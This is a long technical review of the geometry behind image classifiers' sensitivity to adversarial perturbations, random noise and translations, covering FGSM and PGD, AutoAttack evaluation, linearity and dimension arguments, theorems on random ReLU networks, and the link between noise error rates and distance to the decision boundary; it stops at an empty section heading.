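# Why neural networks are sensitive to small input noise and adversarial perturbations: geometric explanations and how far they hold across models

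## What small noise, adversarial perturbations and translations do to image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Neural networks have dominated the task since 2012, when AlexNet far outperformed every rival in the main image-recognition contest (Petersen and Zech, 2025, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*). The best of these networks make few mistakes on ordinary photographs, but a change too small for a person to notice can alter their output if someone has searched for the right change. Random noise can also alter the output, but it has to be much larger. Shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel can have the same effect.

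Most explanations of this sensitivity are geometric. They treat each image as a point in a space and attribute the sensitivity to how close that point lies to regions where the network outputs a different label.

### Images as points and classifiers as regions

A digital image is a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 rows and 32 columns of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 values. If each value has its own axis, the picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, called the input space. Networks trained on the much larger ImageNet collection often use 224 by 224 colour images, which are points in 150,528 dimensions. Many early experiments used MNIST, a collection of grey handwritten digits with 784 values each. Pixel values in this report run from 0 to 1, so one step of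 brightness in an 8-bit image file is 1/255.

An altered copy of the picture is another nearby point. The perturbation is the difference between the two, a vector with one entry per pixel value.

A neural network is a function made of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. A formula called softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. With two classes and logits of 4 and 2, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12.

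A classifier assigns a label to every point in input space, which divides the space into regions. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest logits are equal, and the predicted class changes across it. The error set is the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong. It excludes inputs with no right answer, such as pure static, but can include a blurred image of a cat. A perturbation causes an error when it moves a correctly classified image into the error set, so the classifier's sensitivity to perturbations of that image depends on how far away the error set is and in which directions.

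### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Researchers mostly use two measures of how far a perturbation moves an image. The l2 size is the perturbation's straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The l-infinity size is the largest change to any one pixel value, however many other values change.

The l-infinity and l2 sizes of the same perturbation can differ greatly. If every one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values changes by 8/255, the usual limit in tests on that dataset, the l-infinity size is about 0.031 and the change is hard to see. The l2 size is 8/255 times the square root of 3,072, or about 1.74. Independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each value has an l2 size of about 5.54, and its largest single change is usually between 0.3 and 0.4. The l2 size also grows with the number of pixels, so a change of 8/255 throughout a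 224 by 224 image has an l2 size of about 12.2.

A translation, meaning a shift of the whole picture, looks small to a person but is large in both l-infinity and l2 size. If the left half of a CIFAR-10 image is black and the right half is white, shifting it by one pixel flips a column of 32 pixels between black and white. This changes 96 values by 1 each, so the l-infinity size is 1 and the l2 size is about 9.8. An explanation for errors under tiny pixel changes therefore does not automatically explain translation errors.

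### The discovery of 2013

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the shortest perturbation to an image that makes a network output a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they approximated the solution by using a standard numerical method to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and the network's loss for the chosen label. They adjusted the weighting until the network output that label.

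The search for adversarial perturbations succeeded on every network and image tested. The networks included AlexNet, small MNIST classifiers, and a network with about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled a series of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich" after changes that averaged about 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two brightness steps.

Random noise reduced accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations did. On MNIST, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy down to 0%, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%, even though a person could hardly read the digits. Two of the small networks made no errors on their original training images and misclassified only 5.0% and 4.3% of them under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times that of the adversarial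 perturbations that reduced their accuracy to 0%.

A perturbation computed for one network also misled other networks, and often did so when the experimenters enlarged it slightly. This effect, called transfer, occurred even when the second network was trained on a different half of the data.

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial points are extremely rare but spread so densely through input space, like the rational numbers among the reals, that almost every image has one beside it. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers with weights can stretch a perturbation. These limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is nearly 800,000. This overall limit allows a tiny input change to cause a huge output change, but it doesn't prove that one will. A small overall limit would have ruled out adversarial perturbations.

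### Searching with gradients: FGSM and PGD

Faster searches soon followed, all using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss is a number that is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Training lowers it by adjusting the network's weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixel values. The gradient lists the slope for each pixel value, meaning how fast the loss rises as that value rises. A single backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. For a small perturbation, the change in loss is approximately the sum, over all pixel values, of slope times change.

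That sum shows what to do under an l-infinity limit of ε. Each term is largest when its pixel value moves by the full ε, upward where the slope is positive and downward where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

altered image = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

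With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, where people can still read the digits easily, this single step gave one of their neural networks an error rate of 89.4% and a plain linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

FGSM uses the slopes at the starting point and assumes that they hold all the way. In a real network they change along the route. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

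next image = projection of (current image + α · sign(gradient at the current image))

Here α is the step size. If a pixel value differs from the original by more than ε, the projection moves it back to that limit. Attackers usually start from a random point within the limit and may repeat the search from several such points.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much the extra steps matter. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples to make it resistant, then attacked it within a limit of 8/255:

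| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The network is the same in all four rows, and only the search for adversarial examples improved. For a handful of images, they also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better. They conceded that such methods might miss isolated points with higher loss.

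### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated perturbation size. It is an upper bound on the share of images for which no harmful perturbation of that size exists, because nobody can check every point around an image, and a better search might find an error that the attacks missed. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explain this in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. The difference between the two figures matters a great deal for networks claimed to be robust. It hardly matters for a network with ordinary training, such as the one in that paper, which classified 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0% under attack at 8/255.

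Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that reported robustness can be much too high. They built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Of 49 published defences without a random component, 48 had lower robust accuracy than originally reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from 31.4% to 0%.

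One cause of overestimated robustness is the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant changes no label, but it makes softmax give the winning class a probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss then rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. On one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%, PGD with the usual loss left accuracy at 79.67%, which looks like near-perfect robustness. PGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits lowered accuracy to 41.16%, which shows that the decision boundary was close to many of the images the first attack had failed on.

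Mathematical verification proves, for a given image, that no perturbation within the limit changes the label. It gives a lower bound on robust accuracy but takes a lot of computation. For one MNIST network, Croce and Hein reported a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, while AutoAttack showed it was at most 93.96%. Few networks allow bounds this close. AutoAttack remains a popular benchmark in work as recent as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), but it is a minimum test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists the best known accuracy for each defence next to its AutoAttack figure.

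### Three facts and the competing views

Any explanation has to account for why random noise must be much larger than an adversarial perturbation to change a classifier's output. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the decision boundary usually lies far from the image in a two-dimensional slice of input space along random directions, but very near it in a few special directions. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that if the boundary is close to flat, random noise that crosses it must be longer than the shortest adversarial perturbation by a factor of about the square root of the number of dimensions. That factor would be about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

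Small translations also cause errors, even though they aren't optimized to fool the network and the picture still shows the same object.

The sensitivity appears in linear classifiers and in deep networks with different numbers of layers and different training images. A perturbation that misleads one of these models has a fair chance of misleading another, which would not happen if the sensitivity came from quirks of a single training run.

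The main views are these, and several could be true together:

- Networks respond almost linearly to their input, so thousands of tiny pixel changes, each pushing the same way, add up to a large change in the logits.
- A classifier that errs on even a small share of noisy images must have part of its error set close to the clean image, so adversarial perturbations are what ordinary noise errors should lead one to expect.
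- In a high-dimensional space, almost every point can lie near a set that takes up only a small share of the space, which would put errors next to most images for any classifier that is less than perfect.
- Natural images fill only a thin, low-dimensional part of input space, the data manifold, and training does little to fix the network's behaviour in directions that lead off it.
- The region that a network confidently assigns to each class extends along nearly all the dimensions of input space, so every image lies close to every class; this is the proposal of Salvatore and colleagues.
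- Images contain patterns that predict the label well but that slight changes can reverse, and different networks learn the same ones.

A separate explanation for translation errors is that some layers keep only every second value of a grid, so moving the picture by one pixel changes which values they keep.

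## First view: many tiny pixel changes add up in a nearly linear network

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they are too linear. If a score is a weighted sum of thousands of pixel values, a tiny change to every value can add up to a large change in the score. They thought that ordinary networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. Szegedy and colleagues, who found these perturbations in 2013, had suspected that the strong non-linearity of deep networks caused them.

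### The arithmetic for a linear classifier

Consider a classifier that has only two classes and chooses between them by the sign of one score:

score = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x is the image, with n pixel values, w holds one weight for each of them, and b is a constant. A perturbation η changes the score by w · η. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, an attacker lowers the score most by moving every value the full ε against the sign of its weight, as in FGSM. The score then falls by

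ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

Now suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each value moves up or down. Most of the terms cancel. The change has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the l2 length of w.

The attacker's advantage over chance is therefore ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. If all the weights have the same size, this ratio equals √n (about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image), the same factor as for a nearly flat decision boundary. Gaussian weights give about four fifths of √n. A classifier that used only one pixel value would have a ratio of 1, so the argument applies only to classifiers that spread their weight over many pixels. For example, with 3,072 weights of size 0.05 and an ε of 8/255, an attacker who chooses the sign of each pixel change can change the score by 4.8, while random signs typically change it by 0.09.

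The same sum gives the exact l-infinity distance from an image to the decision boundary:

smallest ε that can flip the label = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖₁

A linear classifier is sensitive when its score on the clean image is small compared with the sum of its absolute weights. Having many pixels makes the sum large but doesn't necessarily keep the score small. Most of the disagreement about this view is over the size of the score.

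### Evidence from trained networks

Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers keep them close to linear because near-linear functions are easier to train. The most common unit, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. On a truly linear classifier, the single step of FGSM is the best possible attack within its limit, so it should also work well on deep networks if they are nearly linear around each image.

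Goodfellow and colleagues found that FGSM worked well. A linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% on FGSM images with an ε of 0.25. Their MNIST neural network gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%. A CIFAR-10 network misclassified 87.15% of FGSM images at an ε of 0.1, on images rescaled to have a standard deviation of about 0.5. In their best-known example, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network from 2014, gave to a photograph of a panda. They used an ε of 0.007, about one step of brightness in an 8-bit image.

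"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tracks the ten logits of an MNIST network as one image is moved further along the FGSM direction. The logits changed along nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range. A nearly linear function would behave this way. The result is hard to reconcile with the earlier suggestion that adversarial points are scattered through input space like the rational numbers.

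If a network is nearly linear, training it on random noise should hardly help against FGSM, because moving pixels up or down at random barely changes a linear score. A network trained on images with every pixel value randomly raised or lowered by ε still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images. Training on FGSM images reduced the error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

A ReLU network divides input space into a great many regions and is exactly linear within each one, because the same units stay active there. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the FGSM direction crosses more region borders than a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. That conclusion is too strong, because the linear argument only needs the gradient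 to change little along the way, which can happen even across many borders if each crossing changes it slightly. The extra crossings in the FGSM direction are still a departure from linearity.

### Does enlarging an image make a classifier more sensitive?

Goodfellow and colleagues assumed that the average size of a weight stays the same as the number of pixels, n, grows, so the change in score caused by the perturbation grows in proportion to n. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score on the clean image also grows in proportion to n. The ratio of the two, which determines whether the label flips, would then stay constant.

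They tested this with a linear support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate two classes by the widest possible gap. One version learned to tell 3s from 7s at the usual 28 by 28 pixels, and another learned from the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the test digits misclassified took perturbations with an l2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. In both cases that is a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so having 51 times as many pixels gave the attacker almost no advantage.

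Tanay and Griffin also built two classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random static, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The support vector machine learned to weight the right half evenly and ignore the left. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes. The sum of absolute weights is large here, but the score of an unperturbed image is just as large.

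Enlarging the images need not matter for a linear classifier. If each pixel is replaced with k copies, and each copy gets 1/k of the original weight, the scores and ‖w‖₁ don't change, so the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary doesn't either. Dividing the weight equally among the copies also gives the smallest ‖w‖₂, which is the quantity a support vector machine penalizes.

A neural network starts from random weights, which shrink more slowly as the number of inputs grows. Engineers usually set the variance of a unit's starting weights in inverse proportion to its number of inputs, which keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer. A unit with k times as many inputs then gets weights that are smaller by a factor of √k rather than k, so the sum of their absolute values grows by a factor of √k. The score on the clean image doesn't grow with it, because random weights mostly cancel on an image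 unrelated to them.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) extended this from a single unit to deep ReLU networks. The slope of a logit with respect to one pixel value is a sum over all the active paths from that pixel to the logit, where each path contributes the product of its weights. They assumed independent random weights with variance 2 divided by the unit's number of inputs, and ReLUs that silence half of their inputs regardless of the weights. When the slope is squared, the cross terms between different paths average to zero, and the expected squared slope is 1/d, where d is the number of pixel values. A typical slope is therefore 1/√d, and the sum of d absolute slopes, which an l-infinity attacker exploits, grows like √d. This result does not depend on the number of layers or their widths.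 It covers fully connected and convolutional layers but not residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

The analysis so far describes a network before training. To test trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks of nearly the same structure at each size. The largest images have 64 times as many values as the originals, so the theory predicts that the summed slopes will be eight times as large. Accuracy was the same at every size, but the summed slopes of the loss on test images grew in proportion to √d, as predicted, and the networks became more vulnerable. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this growth and, when strong enough, removed it, but by then accuracy had started to fall.

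This answers Tanay and Griffin's objection for those networks. Enlarging the images added no information and didn't change the accuracy, but it made the networks easier to mislead. The objection still holds for a well-regularised linear classifier, and it also shows that high dimension alone doesn't make a classifier sensitive, since the result depends on what training does with the extra weights. One likely reason for the difference is that copies of a pixel have the same value in every training image, so the loss doesn't penalise the network's random initial sensitivity to differences between them.

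The test has two weak points. First, the attacks on enlarged images changed pixel values by at most 0.08% of their range, a fifth of one brightness step, so they show what happens very close to the image, not at the usual limit of 8/255. Second, the slopes of the loss on training images shrank during training and stopped depending on image size, while those on test images grew. This may mean that training flattens the network only around the training images. But the slope of the loss also shrinks whenever a network becomes confident in the right answer, so a small slope doesn't prove that the logits have become flat.

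### Theorems about networks with random weights

Several groups have proved that untrained networks are typically sensitive to small perturbations. Their theorems cover networks with random weights and a single output, whose sign gives the predicted class. The input x can be any fixed non-zero point. An untrained network has no correct labels to be judged against, so an adversarial example is defined as a nearby point where the output has the opposite sign.

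If an input x with d values is scaled to length √d, a network with the usual random weights has an output f(x) of size about 1 and a gradient of length about 1. If f were linear, the shortest move that brings the output to zero would have length |f(x)| divided by the length of the gradient, and moving slightly further would flip the output's sign. That distance is also about 1, or 1/√d of the length of x. This would be 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for an image with 150,528 values, apart from constant factors that the theorems do not determine precisely.

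Because f isn't linear, its gradient could shrink or turn before the sign flips. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that when each layer of a ReLU network is far narrower than the one before, so few neurons switch off near x that the gradient keeps at least a constant length. An attacker who follows the gradient in very small steps therefore flips the sign within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. They also tested networks with two to eight layers, trained to sort MNIST digits into odd and even. With the images scaled to a length of 28, gradient descent found a perturbation a few units long for most of them.

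Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step is enough when the network has two layers. With smooth units, the second derivative of f, which measures how fast the gradient changes, is at most about 1/√d. Over a step of length 1, the gradient therefore changes by about 1/√d, which is negligible compared with its length of 1. At that scale f is practically linear, even if it is complicated over longer distances. The proof allows very wide layers, as long as their width grows more slowly than exponentially with d. For ReLUs, which have no second derivative at zero, they bounded the change in the gradient directly and needed a hidden layer somewhat wider than the input. In the ReLU case, a fixed direction that doesn't depend on x could also replace the gradient, which would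 give a universal perturbation.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri then studied deeper networks in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021). They proved that at any fixed depth, a single gradient step of relative size about 1/√d is enough to flip the output's sign, without requiring the layers to shrink. The constants get worse with depth. The proof also requires the narrowest layer to exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest, with an exponent of 240 for each hidden layer, so it applies only to networks far too large to build. If the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, the effect can disappear, because the random network computes an almost constant function and small perturbations don't change its sign. Montanari and Wu returned to two layers in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) and allowed a much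 wider choice of units. The relative size of the perturbation still goes to zero as the network grows, but they give an explicit rate only for units whose output has a bounded slope.

In these theorems, the sensitivity comes from the network rather than the images, since the results hold for any input, including cases where some other classifier would be robust. Daniely and Schacham consider such cases the interesting ones because people manage the same tasks without being fooled. The theorems can't show that training preserves the near-linearity. Bartlett and colleagues leave that question open, and the enlarged CIFAR-10 images provide more direct evidence on it.

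### A comparison with the best possible classifier

The √n ratio explains why random noise has to be so much larger than an adversarial perturbation, but not why adversarial perturbations are so small. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, noting that even an ideal classifier withstands much more random noise than adversarial noise. They therefore compare a neural network's worst case with an ideal classifier's.

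Their most recent version, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), is a two-page student abstract from the AAAI conference. It uses artificial data. Each data point is x = Az, where A is a d by d matrix of random Gaussian numbers and z is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. So x is the sum of A's columns with the signs given by z. The label is the last entry of z, and the dataset includes all 2^d possible lists. The theorem concerns a linear network with any number of layers whose output exactly equals the label at all 2^d points.

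Points with different labels are at least a constant times √d apart, so a classifier that picks the label of the nearest data point can withstand any perturbation up to half that distance. The linear network fails at a distance that doesn't grow with d, so its robustness is only about 1/√d of the ideal. To detect the last sign and ignore the others, the network has to respond only to the part of the last column that is perpendicular to the other columns. The whole column has a length of about √d, but the other d − 1 columns leave just one free direction, and the column's component in that direction has a length of about 1. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression. An attacker only has to change that short component, even though the classes differ along a much longer vector.

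They trained ten such networks with d at 12. In nine of them the measured compression was within 0.05 of the predicted value. In the tenth it was 0.78 rather than the predicted 0.07, but that network had learned a different direction from the one the theorem assumes. For nonlinear networks the abstract gives only a first-order result, which holds for very small changes around a point. The ideal classifier is also a demanding standard, since it has to compare an input with 2^d stored points. The result is best read as a clear example of a classifier with perfect accuracy that is far more fragile than the data require. Photographs may not resemble this data, although the authors report similar compression in networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet.

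Gao and colleagues also disagree with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues about what to measure. They attribute fragility more to the angle between the gradient and the direction that really separates the classes than to the gradient's size. The two accounts are compatible, because a gradient almost at right angles to that direction has to be large for the network to tell the classes apart.

### What near-linearity leaves unexplained

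Linearity doesn't predict which tasks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. A linear classifier is robust on Tanay and Griffin's black and white half-images but not on MNIST digits, because the boundary sits differently relative to the data. They propose that training can tilt the boundary until it runs close to the images, an explanation covered under the fourth view.

Tanay and Griffin also point out that the perturbations look different in the two models. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are plainly visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. The ones that fool GoogLeNet on ImageNet are invisible at normal strength and look like fine-grained static when magnified. Calling both models linear doesn't explain this difference.

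Networks adversarially trained with FGSM often remain vulnerable to attacks with many steps, as Mądry and colleagues found, and this is the hardest fact to reconcile with the linear view. If the loss were linear within the limit ε, FGSM would find the worst perturbation in one step, so further steps would add nothing and a network that had learned to resist FGSM would be safe. Training can evidently lower the loss at the point FGSM reaches while leaving it high elsewhere within the limit, which is possible only if the loss is non-linear. Bubeck and colleagues say that explaining this remaining vulnerability theoretically is still a challenge.

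Simon-Gabriel and colleagues offer a partial explanation. On their enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the loss was on average only half as steep at the original image as around it, so a method that uses only the slope at the original image underestimates the network's vulnerability. Yet when their attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, a little over one brightness level, training against one-step attacks and training against many-step attacks gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. At 8/255, about six times that limit, PGD found many errors that FGSM had missed on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, so the straight-line approximation no longer held well.

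## Second view: errors in random noise already imply adversarial errors nearby

Image classifiers make mistakes on noisy pictures that people can still recognise, and few researchers find this mysterious. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that adversarial perturbations are no more mysterious, because both kinds of error come from the same set of misclassified inputs. If a network misclassifies even 1% of the noisy copies of an image, they expect some of the inputs it misclassifies to lie very close to the clean image. The geometry is the same as in the first view, but the argument only needs the decision boundary to be nearly flat, and doesn't depend on the weights or on how the logits change away from the boundary.

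### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat, everything beyond it is an error, and the shortest distance to it is D. If we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across, because movement parallel to the boundary doesn't bring the image closer to it. Since the noise has the same spread in every direction, its component toward the boundary is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The network errs when this number exceeds D.

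Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. The error rate μ is then Φ(−D/σ), and solving for the distance gives

D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

For error rates below one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative, so D is positive.

Ford and colleagues consider a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. A Gaussian variable is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 from the clean image, closer than the nearest error. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the nearest error is still 0.23 away, but a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. If the direction towards the boundary is spread evenly over the pixels, moving an l2 distance of 0.23 changes each pixel value by about 0.004, or roughly one brightness step.

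The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls:

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| one in a million | 0.48 |
| one in a billion | 0.60 |

Reducing the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a billion thus makes the shortest adversarial perturbation only 2.6 times as long. Even with much heavier noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate has to be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error is more than 5 away in l2 distance. Changes smaller than that are almost imperceptible in ImageNet photographs.

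### What holds for a boundary of any shape

The formula can fail badly when the boundary is curved. If the error set is every point more than 5.71 from a clean CIFAR-10 image, about 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 fall into it. The nearest error is then 5.71 away, but the formula gives 0.23. So we can't conclude from a noise error rate alone that the clean image has an error close by.

It does prove something about the noisy copies. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, applies to any set that Gaussian noise hits with probability μ. The probability that a noisy copy lies within a distance ε of that set is at least

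Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

This equals one half when ε is −σΦ⁻¹(μ). So for error rates below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. The theorem is related to the fact that a circle has the shortest perimeter of any shape with a given area. Here the corresponding shape is a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary), which leaves the noisy copies farthest from an error among all error sets with the same μ. In the example with the distant error set, the median noisy copy is about 0.16 from an error, below the limit of 0.23.

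The inequality holds for any classifier. If a classifier has a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within 0.23. Only a lower error rate in noise can raise that limit. Similar limits for clean images require assumptions about how the images are distributed, which the third view supplies.

### How flat is flat enough?

*Robustness of classifiers* had already shown how much curvature the argument can tolerate, by studying noise that is only partly random. An attacker picks the best perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space. With m = 1 the attacker can only move along one random line, and with m = n the perturbation is fully adversarial.

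A random m-dimensional subspace captures about m/n of the squared length of the direction towards the boundary. Moving one unit within the subspace therefore brings the image only √(m/n) units closer to a flat boundary, so the attacker needs a perturbation √(n/m) times as long as the shortest one. Restricting the attacker to a random 1% of the dimensions makes the perturbation only ten times as long. For a single random line the factor is √n, as in the first view. The √n factor fits the formula of Ford and colleagues, because noise with a typical length of √n times D has σ equal to D, which gives an error rate of 16%. Their worked example has a factor of 24 instead of 55 because it uses an error rate of only 1%.

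The curvature of the boundary between two classes is measured at each point by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary there while staying on one side. R is the smallest such radius over all boundary points and both sides. The theorem requires R to be at least 5n/m times the distance D, multiplied by a further factor that is close to 1 when m is in the hundreds or more. This bound is needed because an attacker in the subspace moves sideways by about √(n/m) times D before crossing the boundary. Over that distance, a surface of radius R bends by about (n/m)D²/(2R), which has to be small compared with D. At the smallest R allowed, it is about a tenth of D.

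For a random 1% of the dimensions, R has to be about 500 times the distance to the boundary. For one random line in a space of 150,528 dimensions, it has to be more than 750,000 times that distance. These conditions are sufficient for the √(n/m) rule, but a network might follow the rule without meeting them.

Real networks followed the rule closely. The researchers tested LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet. They used 1,000 images for each and subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the full number of dimensions. The shortest perturbation found in the subspace averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length. They considered R too hard to measure in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices of the boundary. In these slices, the boundary between any two classes looked almost flat,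 with sharp corners only where it met the boundary with a third class.

They also restricted an attacker to perturbations that combined the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed at random positions and sizes in a picture. These combinations formed a subspace with about one dimension for every 228 in the input space. The attacker could still change the predicted label with a perturbation too faint to see.

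### Measurements of noise and distance in the same networks

Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on five networks. For CIFAR-10 they used the ordinary and the adversarially trained networks released by Mądry and colleagues, and trained another on noisy images. For ImageNet they used two copies of Inception v3, a convolutional network from 2015, one trained with noise and one without. When training with noise, they chose a random noise level between zero and 0.4 for each image.

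For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean image, up to an l2 distance of 1. If the boundary is flat, that distance should be 2.33 times σ. They plotted medians for groups of 50 images, and most points fell close to the predicted line. The grouping hides some of the variation between images, and PGD can only overestimate the distance to the nearest error, so the plots support the formula only as a good approximation.

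The adversarially trained network departed most from the line, with its nearest known errors farther away than expected from its errors in noise. This is possibly because several stretches of boundary surround the image at similar distances. Noise could then cross the boundary in more places, even though the nearest error would be no closer. PGD may also have missed closer errors. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training and noise training both raised the tolerated σ and the distance to the nearest known error on average, with adversarial training having the larger effect on distance and noise training the larger effect on σ.

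To compare the networks with the isoperimetric limit, they made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy. The median distances to the errors PGD found were close to the limit for all five networks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased these distances mainly by reducing the error rate in noise, as the inequality requires once a network is near the limit. Here too, PGD could overestimate the distances and make the networks look closer to the limit than they are.

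A two-dimensional slice through an ImageNet photograph of a panda shows both kinds of error. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary with that class were flat, the formula would place it at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found an error at 0.189. The noise error and the PGD error lie in one connected region of the slice with a nearly straight edge.

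The same photograph also shows how much the formula can leave out. When PGD could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at a distance of only 0.024, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. If the boundary with that class were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would be labelled "indri". Either noise also produces that label often, or this part of the error set extends towards the image in a narrow bulge.

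The most direct evidence of a shared cause comes from a CIFAR-10 image with an error rate of about 1.7% at σ = 0.05. The formula predicts an error at 0.11, and PGD found one at 0.12. Ford and colleagues then averaged many of the noisy copies that the network had misclassified. Each copy was about 2.8 from the clean image, but their average was only 0.33 away, and the network still misclassified it. Averaging cancels the movement parallel to the boundary, which differs from copy to copy, and keeps the movement towards it, which the errors have in common. However, in one slice that passes through two noise errors, the boundary doesn't appear to come near the clean image.

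### Other corruptions and failed defences

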